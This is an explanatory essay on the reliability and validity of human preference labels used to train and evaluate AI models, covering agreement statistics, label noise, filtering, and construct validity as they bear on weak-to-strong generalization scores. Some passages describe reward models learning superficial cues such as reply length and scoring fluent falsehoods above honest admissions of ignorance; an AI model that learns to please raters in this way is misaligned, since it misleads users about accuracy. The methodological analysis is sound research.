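The true score, T, cannot be observed directly. But if two equally precise raters score the same items, their ratings have only the true scores in common, so the correlation between the ratings estimates reliability. The word "true" is slightly misleading, because the true score includes any bias that collecting more ratings would not remove, such as a tendency among all raters to overrate long replies.

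Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors. If one rater has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.35, the pooled ratings of four raters have a reliability of 0.68, and those of nine have a reliability of 0.83. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, and their pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.996, as the formula predicts. Pooled figures like this one should not be compared with figures for single raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset about advertising in chatbot replies, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for preferences averaged over random halves of the data, and warns against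 treating these as a ceiling on human performance.

Unreliable scores also hide relationships. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates how strongly two things would correlate if both were free of error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a researcher measures rater agreement and performance gap recovered (PGR) for many concepts, and their true correlation is 0.7. If the agreement scores have a reliability of 0.6, the PGR scores have a reliability of 0.4, and the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation will be only about 0.34. Since PGR is often very noisy, a weak correlation in such a study would not rule out a strong relationship.

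### Agreement beyond chance

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all preference pairs, so raw percentages look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each used the labels at the same rates as before but assigned them independently of the other. When each reply is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. In this balanced case, kappa also equals the correlation between the two raters' labels. If the raters are equally accurate, that correlation is the reliability of a single rating.

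Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. It calculates the disagreement expected by chance from everyone's pooled ratings, which treats the raters as interchangeable. Quadratic-weighted kappa also penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two raters.

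The same labels can give very different agreement scores depending on the coefficient. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images. Their average exact agreement was 57.6%, average weighted kappa was 0.531, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.350.

### Published agreement rates

Most agreement figures for preference data are raw percentages, but which people they compare varies. OpenAI compared hired labellers with one another in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Anthropic compared crowdworkers with its own researchers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *HREF* (2024), which covers eleven kinds of task, compares each annotator with the others and allows ties.

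The judgements differ too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) measured helpfulness and safety separately, then together as a single overall preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asked three experts to compare each pair of research reports. *PADMÉ* (2026) had three annotators judge 150 pairs, and *TaP* (2025) used replies to 300 prompts.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
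|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Summaries | Labellers | 72% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Crowdworkers | 66.5% |
| *Safe RLHF*, both in one verdict | Crowdworkers | 61.7% |
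| *HREF* | Each annotator and the others | 67.0% (59.5–74.3% by task) |
| Research reports | Experts | 71.4% |
| *PADMÉ* | Annotators | about 68%, from 51% unanimous |
| *TaP* | Annotators | nearly 80% |

Preference raters usually agree on about two thirds to three quarters of pairs. If factual judgements were much more reliable, raters should agree on them far more often. The fairest comparison has the same people judge the same material both ways, as *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) did at NVIDIA. Annotators scored chatbot replies for helpfulness and correctness, and their initial agreement was almost identical, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.472 for correctness. But the two scores correlate at 0.94 in the released data, so the annotators may hardly have distinguished helpfulness from correctness.

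Agreement on the research reports was higher in law (0.503) and science (0.476) than in daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348), which gives a little more support to the idea that facts are easier to agree on. These experts were still giving an overall preference, though, rather than checking facts. In *PairPref*, two annotators judged whether a stated preference applied to a situation and agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. So some judgements about preferences can be highly reliable when the question is narrow.

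Agreement can be low even when raters are careful and understand the concept, because items that hardly differ have little true variance, which lowers reliability. In HelpSteer2, the initial kappa for coherence was only 0.169, but most of the replies were coherent, with an average of 3.6 out of 4 in the released data.

### Agreement after filtering

Reported agreement is much higher in newer datasets. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for preferences. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart.

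Keeping the three most similar votes would make almost any ratings look reliable. With two options, any five votes include at least three identical ones, so five people tossing coins would appear to agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, and even weaker when a pair has only three ratings, but it still inflates agreement.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement. The raw preference ratings had a kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the team selected the closest ratings and removed pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after it also removed pairs with no clear overall winner. For the earlier helpfulness scores, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because the team clarified its guidelines along the way. The released dataset leaves out about half of all those annotations.

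Filtering may still be a good way to make training data. But the high kappas measure agreement only on the pairs and ratings left after filtering, so they do not show that people agree about helpfulness in general.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a consensus answer and that each rater independently gives it with probability *q*. Two raters agree if both match the consensus or both miss it:

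agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for *q* gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For 63% agreement, *q* is about 0.755. The majority of three such raters matches the consensus with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.85

so three mediocre raters make a fairly good one. For InstructGPT's training labellers, with 72.6% agreement, *q* is 0.84 and the majority of three is right 93% of the time.

Applying this to Anthropic's 63% assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate. If the researchers matched the consensus 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would match it about 66% of the time. Accuracy can also vary within a group. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of each annotator of MultiPref, a public set of 10,000 preference pairs, and most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.8.

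In OpenAI's summary data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with OpenAI's researchers equally often. If everyone is equally accurate and errors are independent, a majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons, because it preferred to label more comparisons.

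The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If instead 26% of pairs are obvious and raters split evenly on the other 74%, agreement is still 63% (26% + 74%/2), but there is no consensus on those 74% for a majority vote of three to recover. Collecting three ratings per pair would not distinguish the two cases, because all three raters would agree on 44.5% of pairs in both.

### Why agreement is not a model's ceiling

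People often treat human agreement as the highest score a model can reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound. It infers that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap, and that the remaining errors largely come from ambiguous pairs.

A model that always picks the more popular reply can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because only one side of the comparison is noisy. Against the label of a single randomly chosen rater, the best possible accuracy lies between

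agreement and (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 71.4% of pairs, the limit on a model's measured accuracy is between 71.4% and 82.7%. The lower value applies if every pair is either obvious or a toss-up, and the upper one if all pairs are equally difficult. The limit is higher if the test label is a majority vote. The model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

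InstructGPT's reward models invite the same mistake. They predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly the labellers' agreement with one another, but the limit could have been as high as 83.6%. (Their accuracy fell only to 69.6% on labellers whose data they had not seen.)

Some models agree with the average human score more closely than individual people do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support human agency, OpenAI's o3 model reached an alpha of 0.583 with the average human score, while individual annotators reached 0.320 with the average of the others. A model may therefore still be able to learn the consensus on a concept that matters for alignment when agreement among annotators is low.

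### Noise in the test labels

Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the item and whatever the model answers. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Here is what happens to three models when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
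|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 65% | 75% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Measured accuracy, e = 0.2 | 59% | 65% | 71% | 0.5 |

Random noise in the test labels multiplies both gaps by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.6 here, and this factor cancels when we divide one gap by the other to get PGR. Such noise therefore cannot by itself explain why PGR was only about 0.1 on the ChatGPT comparisons.

Noise makes PGR harder to measure because it shrinks the gap between supervisor and ceiling from 20 points to 12, while the sampling error of each score stays about the same. Estimating PGR with the same precision would take almost three times as many test pairs. Extreme values like those Le and colleagues found therefore become more likely.

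One remedy is to use more raters per label. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, for example, used helpfulness test labels that each came from four raters. If a single rater matches the consensus with probability 0.755, the measured gap is 51% of the true gap. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises that to 70%.

### Noise in the training labels

Random errors in the ceiling's training labels do not cancel out in the same way. They can keep the strong model from learning the target as well as it could, which lowers the score that PGR treats as full success. If noisy labels reduced the ceiling in the table from 85% to 80% and left the other two models unchanged, PGR would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

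The supervisor also trains on gold labels, so its score will probably fall as well. The student is partly protected because the supervisor cannot predict errors that follow no pattern, and so mostly won't reproduce them when it labels new examples. The student therefore learns from the supervisor's systematic errors rather than the raters' random ones. This could be why some of Le and colleagues' students beat a strong model trained on gold labels. In such cases, label noise makes PGR look too high, which is the opposite of what would explain the ChatGPT result.

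How much noisy labels harm a strong model is less clear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when its training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. But in OpenAI's summary experiments, removing low-confidence labels made reward models less accurate, and excluding labellers with poor agreement didn't help. With plenty of data, a model can average out many random errors, and discarding examples leaves it with less to learn from.

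### Disagreements about taste

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2 before filtering, and concluded that most came from differing preferences. It counted a pair as a disagreement if annotators chose different replies, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. These disagreements made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

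The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, using 100 disagreements from each dataset. They then labelled 50 more from each to check whether they agreed on the causes, and their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was involved in 38% of MultiPref's cases and 44% of HelpSteer2's. For example, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53 when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace. Format was involved in 20% and 32% of cases. Another common cause was an ambiguous prompt, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server". Factual errors and other faults in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%.

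These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and a long reply can attract careless raters as well as those who like detail. Still, the results suggest that disagreement is concentrated on pairs where both replies have merits, rather than being noise spread evenly over all pairs.

That matters for PGR because the noise cancels only if it is equally common wherever the models' scores differ. Suppose 50 of 100 test pairs are clear and correctly labeled, and the other 50 are contested, with 40% of their labels going against the majority's taste. The average error rate is still 20%, and the true scores are still 65, 75 and 85.

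If the student's ten-point gain is all on clear pairs and the ceiling's further ten points are all on contested ones, the measured scores are 61, 71 and 73, for a PGR of 0.83. If the gains are the other way round, the scores are 61, 63 and 73, for a PGR of 0.17. Uneven noise could therefore produce a low PGR only if the student's gains came more from contested pairs than the ceiling's further gains did. Researchers could check this by reporting PGR separately for clear and contested pairs, using a dataset such as MultiPref that keeps each annotator's choice.

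Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual annotation instead of the majority choice. Using the difference in scores to detect divided opinions worked slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores were better at detecting them, and the best of these were about as accurate as ordinary ones at predicting preferences. A weak supervisor built in the usual way will therefore give the student confident labels for pairs on which people were split, with nothing in the labels to indicate the disagreement.

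### Items, raters and occasions

An agreement rate cannot show whether raters have different tastes or are just inconsistent. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error term of the classical model with several sources of variance. For ratings of many items by several people on several occasions, these include

- the item, since some replies really are better than others
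- the rater, since some people are stricter than others
- the occasion, since everyone may be more generous on one day than another
- item × rater, since one person may like brief answers more than others do
- whatever remains, including momentary lapses

The theory also allows for interactions with the occasion. In a generalizability study, researchers estimate each component by having the same raters score the same items more than once. They then use the estimates in a decision study to work out how many raters and occasions they need. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to human and AI scores for a Chinese language exam.

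Leaving out the occasion terms for simplicity, the reliability of an average over *R* raters who each rate every item *O* times is

Var(item) / (Var(item) + Var(item × rater)/R + Var(rest)/(R × O))

The rater component drops out because strictness affects all items equally and therefore does not change their ranking. The table compares two invented datasets with the same total variance. Raters disagree mainly because of taste in one and mainly because of lapses in the other.

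| | Different tastes | Momentary lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Item × rater variance | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Remaining variance | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Reliability, one rating | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Reliability, four raters once each | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reliability, one rater four times | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of a rater with themselves | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The two datasets look the same when each rater sees an item only once, however many raters there are, and developers normally collect preference labels this way. Telling the datasets apart requires the same raters to judge the same items again. When a student model is trained on the labels, the effects of raters' lapses average out as examples accumulate, but differences in taste can leave the student with a blend of what several groups want. Whether such groups exist is a separate question about the structure of the concept.

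The few available repeat ratings suggest different sources of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of personalized replies again after three days and chose the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If their choices were about evenly balanced, the correlation between their first and second choices is roughly 0.36, which suggests many lapses or changes of mind. Consistency was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators gave stable answers when they saw the same pair again in reverse order, but differed from one another on overall similarity and meaning. This disagreement looks more like a difference in taste, although they were judging how alike two replies were rather than which was better.

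*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes separating real preferences from measurement artifacts in preference data by checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times, with different wording and with the replies in a different order. Inconsistent answers would count as artifacts, and consistent differences between people would count as real preferences.

### When raters share an error

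None of these measures detects a mistake that all raters make. If every rater prefers a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", agreement is perfect, repeated ratings are stable, and generalizability theory treats the result as a real difference between the replies. Psychologists distinguish reliability from validity, which is whether a score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure.

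Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Anthropic tested its preference models on a question about US presidential elections, and the models scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic notes that the wrong answer, which its researchers wrote, may have been unlike the training data.

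Errors that raters share can distort PGR severely, because the same kind of rater usually labels both the ceiling model's training data and the test data. For example, if all raters made the same mistake on 20 of 100 pairs, the gold labels for those 20 pairs would be wrong.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 sound pairs | 52 | 60 | 68 | |
| Repeats the raters' mistake on the other 20 | 14 | 8 | 18 | |
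| Measured score | 66 | 68 | 86 | 0.10 |
| True score | 58 | 72 | 70 | 1.17 |

Measured against the gold labels, the student has recovered a tenth of the gap, as in OpenAI's reward modelling experiments. It is actually more accurate than the ceiling model, which learned the raters' mistake more thoroughly. Gold labels can also overstate recovery. A student that was no better than its supervisor on the sound pairs, but repeated the mistake 18 times, would have a measured PGR of 0.2 and a true one of −0.33. Nobody knows how much distortion of this kind occurred in the 2023 study, and high agreement among the labellers would not have ruled it out.

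OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who supplied its training labels, since this shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people. Using AI models as raters doesn't solve the problem. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people, but models trained on similar data may share biases.

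It is also unclear whether discussion makes labels more accurate. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries separately, they agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the more persuasive researchers may have talked the others into agreeing.

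To look for a shared bias, researchers need information besides the ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory for AI ratings of language learners, recommends adding two checks to a generalizability study. One compares the ratings with those of trained human raters, and the other uses regression to test whether irrelevant features predict the scores. For chatbot replies, length is an obvious feature to test, though some effect of length would be legitimate if people want more detail. Researchers have to decide what helpfulness includes before they can call the rest of the effect a bias.

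## Whether a label names one definite thing

A concept has construct clarity when the people using it can state what it includes, what it excludes and where it applies. Zhang, Gable and Rai (2016), in *Toward Principles of Construct Clarity*, build on an editorial from 2010 by the management researcher Roy Suddaby, who described clear constructs as "robust categories that distil phenomena into sharp distinctions" that other researchers can understand. Suddaby divides clarity into four parts:

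- a definition that captures the concept's essential properties, briefly and without circularity
- scope conditions, meaning the places, times and values for which the concept holds
- relationships to other concepts, including those that overlap with it in meaning
- coherence, meaning that the first three parts fit together logically

Helpfulness often falls short on several of these. Defining a helpful reply as one that helps the user is circular. Defining it as one that brings the user closer to their goal is better, but raters still don't know what to do when the user wants flattery or instructions for a weapon. They also don't know whether correctness is part of helpfulness or only one of its causes.

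A concept can be clear even when raters disagree about how to apply it. Two weak chess players will often disagree about which move is best in a position, although "the best move" is a clear concept. Raters can also agree when the concept is vague. Five people may all prefer the same poem although none of them could say what "better" covers, or they may all be using an easy cue such as length. A clear concept can also have a bad test, because a test is valid only if it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

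Some concepts have no neat boundary. *Recommendations for Creating Better Concept Definitions*, which the organizational researcher Philip Podsakoff and colleagues published in 2016, covers both concepts that have necessary and sufficient conditions, as "even number" does, and family resemblances, whose members share many features but need not all share any one. Helpfulness looks like a family resemblance. A good recipe and good legal advice are helpful in different ways, so a definition has to explain how the features combine. The definition can still suffer from deficiency, which is leaving out something that belongs, or contamination, which is including something that doesn't.

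*Conjunctionitis* examined 736 definitions from three marketing journals, which academics and lay people had judged for ambiguity and vagueness. Definitions with both "and" and "or" were vaguer and more ambiguous. Wen, Ankner and colleagues labelled training data for an assistant using the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", which has a similar problem even though it contains only "and". If A is more helpful and B is more honest, the statement could be false because A isn't better in all three respects, or true because A is better overall.

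### One name for two things, and two names for one

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example without using the term. One psychologist may take "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people, while another also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can then convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

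"Honesty" carries the same risk. Facet theory, which the psychologist Louis Guttman proposed in the 1950s, offers one way to separate its meanings. Researchers put related concepts into a common framework and identify the respects, or facets, in which they differ. Two facets are enough to separate three meanings of honesty.

| Meaning of "honesty" | What the rater assesses | What the rater compares it with |
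|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each statement | The facts |
| Sincerity | Each statement | What the speaker believes |
| Candour | The whole reply | What the listener would want to know |

A person who repeats a common myth in good faith is sincere but inaccurate. A sales pitch that makes only true statements but omits the one fact that would stop the customer from buying is accurate but not candid. If some raters reward accuracy and others candour, a student trained on their labels may learn a blend that nobody intended. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, measures accuracy. Reporting what a model represents as true is closer to sincerity, and a high TruthfulQA score is not direct evidence that the model does this.

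"Safety" has the same problem. Ye and colleagues had models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, whereas the crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* compared the safety of replies. A refusal to provide a poison recipe is a safe reply to an unsafe prompt. The word also overlaps with "harmlessness", since Le and colleagues counted PKU-SafeRLHF among their harmlessness datasets. Those datasets may use "harmless" in different senses, which could be one reason a student's gains on one did not always carry over to another.

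The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) describes how this happens in research on work and organizations through construct proliferation, in which researchers introduce supposedly unique constructs that duplicate existing ones. HelpSteer2 may be an example in AI data. Its scores for helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated, but the annotators may have failed to separate two different things.

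Both fallacies would distort predictions of PGR from the properties of concepts. If a researcher compared 30 concepts and ten of them were helpfulness under other names, the researcher would have far fewer than 30 independent cases. If "safety" meant one thing in the measure of clarity and another in the measure of PGR, the comparison would be meaningless for that concept.

### Validity as a network of predictions

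Researchers can't check a test of anxiety against a perfect measure, because none exists. Cronbach and Meehl propose testing a network of predictions instead. They call it a nomological network, a system of laws that connect a construct, such as anxiety, to other constructs and to things people can observe. Defining a construct means stating the laws in which it occurs.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. They then add that it correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The anxiety theory predicts this pattern and the ambition theory doesn't,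 so anxiety becomes the better interpretation, though Cronbach and Meehl insist that the evidence never proves it correct.

A network for honesty could work the same way. The score should fall when a researcher inserts a falsehood into a reply and be lower for a model instructed to deceive. Politeness should have little effect on the score.

The same reasoning can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the target. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, the square of 0.60 gives a tentative lower limit of 36%, so the creativity share would be between 36% and 84%. A developer could do this for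 a reward model, with reply length in place of arithmetic knowledge and users' success at their tasks in place of the laboratory task. But the developer would first have to define helpfulness as independent of length.

A score can also fit too well. Intelligence test items are initially chosen because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl say an item that correlates at 0.95 with age among primary school children would be suspect. EleutherAI's near-perfect results on three ETHICS datasets deserve the same suspicion.

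Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become better than the judgements that produced it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the earliest thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent, and their readings fitted simpler laws, such as stable melting points, so physicists eventually trusted them over touch. Similarly, early users of the Binet intelligence scale valued it because it matched teachers' opinions. By 1955, a psychologist would not have dismissed a child's IQ score of 135 just because three teachers called the child stupid.

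This is very close to the goal of weak-to-strong training. The teacher's opinion is the weak label, and the test can end up more accurate than the teacher. It also suggests that researchers could recognize success on tasks without reliable gold labels by checking whether the student's disagreements with its supervisor make the wider network fit better. For example, they could check whether the code it approves crashes less often. Such checks require observable consequences, and some important targets may have few of them.

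Psychologists have not always followed their own advice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers use such networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. AI researchers can borrow the method, but a questionnaire's wide use in psychology does not show that it is valid.

### Separating the trait from the method

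Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a mix of a trait and the method used to measure it. One person's ratings of two traits may correlate because the traits are related, or because that person rates everyone generously. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the correlations between these measurements.

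Here is an invented matrix for chatbot replies. People rate each reply for honesty and helpfulness, and a model judge scores the same two traits. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Honesty, people | Helpfulness, people | Honesty, model | Helpfulness, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, people | (0.70) | | | |
| Helpfulness, people | 0.60 | (0.75) | | |
| Honesty, model | 0.40 | 0.45 | (0.90) | |
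| Helpfulness, model | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements.

1. Different methods should agree about the same trait. People and the model correlate at 0.40 on honesty and 0.55 on helpfulness, so there is some agreement.
2. That agreement should be higher than any correlation between different traits measured by different methods. Helpfulness passes, since 0.55 is above 0.45 and 0.35. Honesty fails, because the model's honesty scores follow people's ratings of helpfulness (0.45) more closely than their ratings of honesty (0.40).
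3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Both traits fail, because people's two ratings correlate at 0.60 and the model's at 0.75.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever method the researcher uses. Two traits have only one relationship, so this requires a third trait, such as politeness.

A strong student trained on the model judge's honesty labels would probably learn a general impression of quality, even though the judge's ratings are highly reliable. Random error in the ratings doesn't explain the judge's failure to single out honesty. After correction for unreliability, its honesty scores correlate at 0.50 with people's honesty ratings, still below the 0.55 correlation between those scores and people's helpfulness ratings.

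Real matrices can look much worse. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, which Campbell and Fiske reprint, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy but at only 0.12 with honesty scores on a word-association test. Those scores correlated slightly more, at 0.16, with classmates' ratings of poise. The word-association test was unreliable, but correcting for that would raise the 0.12 only to about 0.22. In an animal experiment, the researcher measured both hunger and thirst with an activity wheel, which mostly recorded how active the animals were. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest.

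Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. The agreement rates in the previous section are at the reliability end because they compare people who answered the same question about the same pairs. A model judge that learned from similar human ratings may share the raters' habits, so adding one helps less than it seems to. More independent ways to measure honesty would be checking statements against documents or comparing a model's answers with a probe of its activations.

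### Whether the attribute exists

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this approach is misdirected. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argue that correlations with other attributes don't make a test valid, so researchers should instead study how the attribute affects the scores.

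A researcher could test whether a reward model's score measures accuracy by replacing one true statement in a reply with a false one, keeping the length and tone the same. If the score measures accuracy, it should fall, and it should stay about the same when the researcher changes only the tone. This test can separate accuracy from confidence even if the two almost always occur together in ordinary replies, which would make them hard to separate using correlations.

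The requirement that the attribute exists is harder to meet. Accuracy exists in the sense that statements match the facts or don't. Sincerity exists in a model only if the model has something enough like beliefs that its statements can match them. Helpfulness ratings might come from a reply's real effect on the user, or only from the raters' reactions. If they come only from the raters' reactions, a student that "recovers helpfulness" has learned to predict raters, and it makes no sense to ask whether it understands helpfulness better than they do.

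Requiring a single attribute to cause the scores may be too strict for everyday use. A composite such as overall quality can help people choose between replies without meeting that requirement. But Borsboom and colleagues identify an assumption that weak-to-strong research normally makes without saying so, which is that there is something beyond the content of the labels for the strong model to be right about.

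### What observers can see

Personality psychologists have asked a similar question about which traits observers agree on in other people. They usually expect more agreement about visible traits, such as talkativeness, than about private ones, such as a tendency to worry. They also expect less agreement about strongly evaluative traits, whose names praise or condemn, as "dishonest" does. Raters who saw the same behaviour may still differ in how harsh they are willing to be.

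A trait's visibility may affect agreement less than it appears to. When 672 adults and people who knew them well described the adults' personalities, agreement on 30 traits ranged from a correlation of 0.38 for openness to feelings to 0.57 for excitement seeking. Those extremes fit the idea that people agree more on visible traits, but how much the adults differed on each trait accounted for about half of the variation in agreement. Similarly, it is easier to agree about who is tall when heights vary widely. The low agreement on coherence in HelpSteer2 looks like the same effect.

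It is easy to see whether a chatbot's reply is brief, but judging its accuracy requires outside knowledge, and its harmlessness can depend on what a stranger does next. Honesty and harmlessness are also strongly evaluative. If the analogy holds, agreement should therefore be low on several concepts that matter for alignment.

The comparison between rating people and rating chatbots has limits. Two friends of the same person have seen different episodes from that person's life, but two raters of a chatbot reply have read the same words, so their disagreements must come from something else, such as different knowledge, standards or levels of attention. The comparison is also weak for self-ratings, because people draw on private information when they describe themselves, while a chatbot's description of itself may largely reflect what its developers trained it to say.

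Visibility makes rival concepts easier to judge, as well as the target. Length, for example, is about the most visible property a reply can have, so a weak supervisor can judge it almost perfectly. The supervisor's labels will tend to be good if the target is visible, but if the target is hidden and a rival is visible, the supervisor will probably fall back on the rival and make systematic errors. The target's visibility compared with its rivals' should therefore predict elicitation, but studies of rater agreement don't usually measure it.

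### Whether a clearer target is easier to elicit

A clearer definition could help raters apply the concept, help the weak supervisor learn it from them, or help the strong student directly if the definition is in its prompt. The evidence is strongest for raters. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one combined verdict. Separate questions spare raters from having to weigh safety against helpfulness. NVIDIA's clearer guidelines may also have raised agreement on HelpSteer2, but the size of any effect is unclear because NVIDIA also filtered the data.

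These are gains in agreement between people, and none of the datasets comes with a test of whether a strong student learns more from a weak supervisor after the definition improves. The weak-to-strong results suggest that a clear definition is not enough, since students in the chess experiments learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors even though the target was completely clear.

A model can apply a concept that isn't very clear. "More helpful and harmless" is a vague instruction, yet Shrivastava and colleagues needed only one randomly labelled example to get most of the available accuracy from a base model, probably because the example clarified the task. Clarifying the concept can also raise accuracy, so an experiment would have to separate the two effects.

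The earlier worked example shows when a better definition should make a difference. In that example, the supervisor was biased toward long replies, and helpfulness and length disagreed on a fifth of comparisons. Suppose two revised definitions improve the labels on different comparisons, while the student's assumed error rate stays at one label in five.

| Definition | Accuracy where the concepts agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Overall accuracy | Average change in log odds per label |
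|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 35% | 71% | −0.083 |
| Clearer about ordinary cases | 90% | 35% | 79% | −0.083 |
| Clearer about length | 80% | 55% | 75% | +0.028 |

The revised definition that is clearer about ordinary cases produces the most accurate labels, but a student trained on enough of them still learns to prefer long replies. A revision that is clearer about length teaches the right concept, even though its labels are less accurate. Comparing the two by average agreement rate could easily make the first look better. A useful definition tells raters how to decide cases where the target concept and a likely rival would lead to different labels, for instance by saying that extra detail counts only if the user needs it.

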